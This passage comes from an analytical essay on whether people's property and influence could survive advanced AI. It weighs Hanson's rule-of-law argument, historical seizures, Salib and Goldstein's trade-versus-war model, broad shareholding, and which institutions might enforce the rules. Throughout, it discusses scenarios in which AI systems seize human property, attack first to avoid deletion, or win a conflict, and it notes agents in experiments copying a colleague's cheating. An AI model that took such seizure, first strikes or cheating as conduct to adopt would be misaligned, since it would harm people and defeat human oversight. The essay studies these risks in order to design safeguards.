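Some simple arithmetic shows how strong that fear has to be. Let *h* be the victims' share of all property, and let *d* be the share of its value that property loses when frightened owners invest less and spend more on guards. The other owners held 1 − *h* before the seizure and hold 1 − *d* after it. Ignoring the cost of the seizure itself, they gain only if

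*d* < *h*.

If people own 2 percent of everything, seizing it leaves the takers worse off when the resulting fear lowers property values by more than 2 percent. If people own 60 percent, the fear has to lower values by more than 60 percent. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger for a modest pension than for a dominant holding, and people will start out owning nearly everything.

It also assumes that the other owners regard the victims as like themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this on the grounds that a man who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief. AI systems could likewise rob people and still trust one another, perhaps because they could inspect one another's programs. The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws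 give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predicts that the human inhabitants would soon be in charge.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* is more sympathetic to Hanson but criticizes the same part of his argument. If society has one obvious dividing line, everybody can guess which side others will take, and seizing property along that line looks like a special case. The essay proposes having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures under a single law, so that the line is hard to draw.

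### Seizures that stopped at a line

Owners have often felt safe while their government seized another group's property. Henry VIII of England seized the monasteries' land between 1536 and 1540 and sold much of it to nobles and gentlemen. The buyers kept the land even when his daughter Mary restored Catholicism. In 1832 Georgia distributed Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. The US Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the state ignored the ruling. In the 1930s the Nazi government seized Jewish businesses or forced their owners to sell, while most other German firms kept their property and went on investing.

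Seizing one group's property has sometimes alarmed others. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign lenders could not recover money from imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. The Soviet campaign against "kulaks", or rich peasants, had no clear definition of a kulak, and ordinary peasants expected to be next. Many slaughtered their animals, and the country's cattle herd shrank by over 40 percent between 1928 and 1933. The peasants' reaction hurt the government, but it continued the campaign.

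These are a few chosen cases, but they suggest that a seizure stays contained when other owners could not fall into the victims' group and when the victims cannot get a court order enforced. Weak business ties between the victims and everyone else may also help, though the Nazi case counts against relying on that. German Jews had customers, colleagues and relatives throughout society, the kind of integration Hanson expected to protect people.

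The line between people and AI systems is at least as clear as any of these. But unlike the Cherokee, people start with the votes, the courts and the army on their side.

### Trading instead of fighting

Salib and Goldstein rely on the value of trade, not on the alarm of other owners. They assume that some AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's. Today such a system is property that its owner may delete, so each side has a reason to attack first. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

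Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal ban on deleting AI systems would not prevent conflict, because people could drop it as soon as it became expensive. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that the systems have something to lose by fighting. In their model, a single trade, such as computing time for a vaccine, is small enough for a court to enforce and earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Arbel and colleagues also want AI agents to own assets, but their reason is that victims would then have something to seize.

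The sum leaves out impatience. If each side values the next trade less than the present one, endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is under 0.06 percent per trade. That limit is about 20 percent a year with one trade a day and about 0.7 percent a year with one trade a month, so the argument depends on frequent trade.

People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour. An AI system that is short of computing power might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy too and the system would gain more by taking it than by trading with them.

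There is some evidence that economic ties promote peace. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

Even a lasting peace might leave people with much less property. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between people and AIs that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. By fighting, each can expect 40 percent of the original resources, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more. If the AIs had a 90 percent chance of winning, they could expect 72 percent from a war, and people could expect 8. Both would still prefer peace, but only on terms that left people with between 8 and 28 percent.

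Salib and Goldstein accept that neither humans nor AI systems can credibly promise not to seize the courts. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves freely. Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest restricting AI ownership of assets. The two groups disagree about whether wealth would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace before it gave them the means to do without people.

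### Shares, votes and courts

Broad shareholding would make human property harder to separate from the property of AI companies. If most families owned part of these companies, a government could not easily seize their shares without alarming the other investors. About 60 percent of Americans now own shares, but the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of the value.

Wide ownership has also failed to protect property from a determined government. In 2010 Hungary told about 3 million people with private pension savings to transfer those savings to the state or lose most of their claim to a state pension, and nearly all complied.

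Owners can also lose influence without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite a strong starting position. But the aristocracy did well by Hanson's standard of a comfortable retirement, since it and the gentry still owned about 30 percent of England in 2019, according to an estimate by the campaigner Guy Shrubsole.

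Salib and Goldstein note that foreigners' property is often secure in countries where they cannot vote, because heavy taxes would drive away their business. Votes matter most to people whose business the government does not need.

Courts can enforce only the rights that the law gives people. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that it needs the legislature's approval each year. A resident who owned shares would have had a stronger claim.

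### Which enforcer?

States are not the only possible enforcers. AI companies already control what their models may do, and agents could refuse to deal with thieves.

| Enforcer | Stake in protecting people | Horizon | Who can restrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Taxes, votes, and the loyalty of soldiers and officials | A few years for an elected government, much longer for the state | Voters, courts, other states, officials who refuse orders |
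| AI company | Fees, while people can pay them | Long for a secure leader, short in a close race | States, competitors, customers who can leave |
| Agents policing agents | Trade, while people have something to sell | As long as they expect to run and to own things | Other agents, and whoever controls their computers |
| Several at once | Different for each | Mixed | One another, unless they combine |

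A company can cut off a thieving agent in seconds, which no court can do. But a company that also settled disputes would be like a rollup operator whose users could not leave. Agents look like the weakest candidate for enforcing the rules, since in experiments so far they have copied a colleague's successful cheating far more often than they have punished it.

States have the best claim to enforce the rules while they need people, but AI threatens to remove that need. Dividing enforcement among several institutions would protect people more than trusting any single enforcer, as it did in England when the crown, Parliament and the courts had to cooperate. For example, companies could block AI agents while courts heard the appeals. This would offer little protection if the police, the judges and the companies all relied on the same model, because whoever controlled that model could influence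 them all.

### Keeping governments dependent on citizens

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose spreading AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, so that governments would keep taxing people's work. They would also make institutions more democratic and guard against AI catastrophes without central control. But a company that replaces its workers may undercut one that assists them, as their own theory predicts.

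Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidize their participation in important work. But they warn that a government that distributes AI's income gains power over everyone who depends on it. The payments also don't make the government need the people who receive them. A US law of July 2025 avoids part of this problem by giving each child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in a stock fund that the child owns. At 7 percent a year, the money would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turned 18, too little to live on or to bargain with.

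Other proposals give people more say in decisions. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, recommends citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people at machine speed. A government that no longer needed its citizens could ignore both the assemblies and the delegates.

A government could not easily ignore human soldiers and officials, which is a reason to keep people in those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would require human oversight of critical decisions, but they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gave up automation might fall behind its rivals. A legislature could instead authorize automated police and weapons for one year at a time, as the English Parliament did with military discipline, and they would stop working unless it renewed the authorization. This limit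 would be effective only if the government's own engineers could not remove it.

Evidence from oil states suggests adopting such rules early. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Citizens can bargain for limits on the government while it still needs their taxes and service, but they may have little to offer once it no longer needs them.
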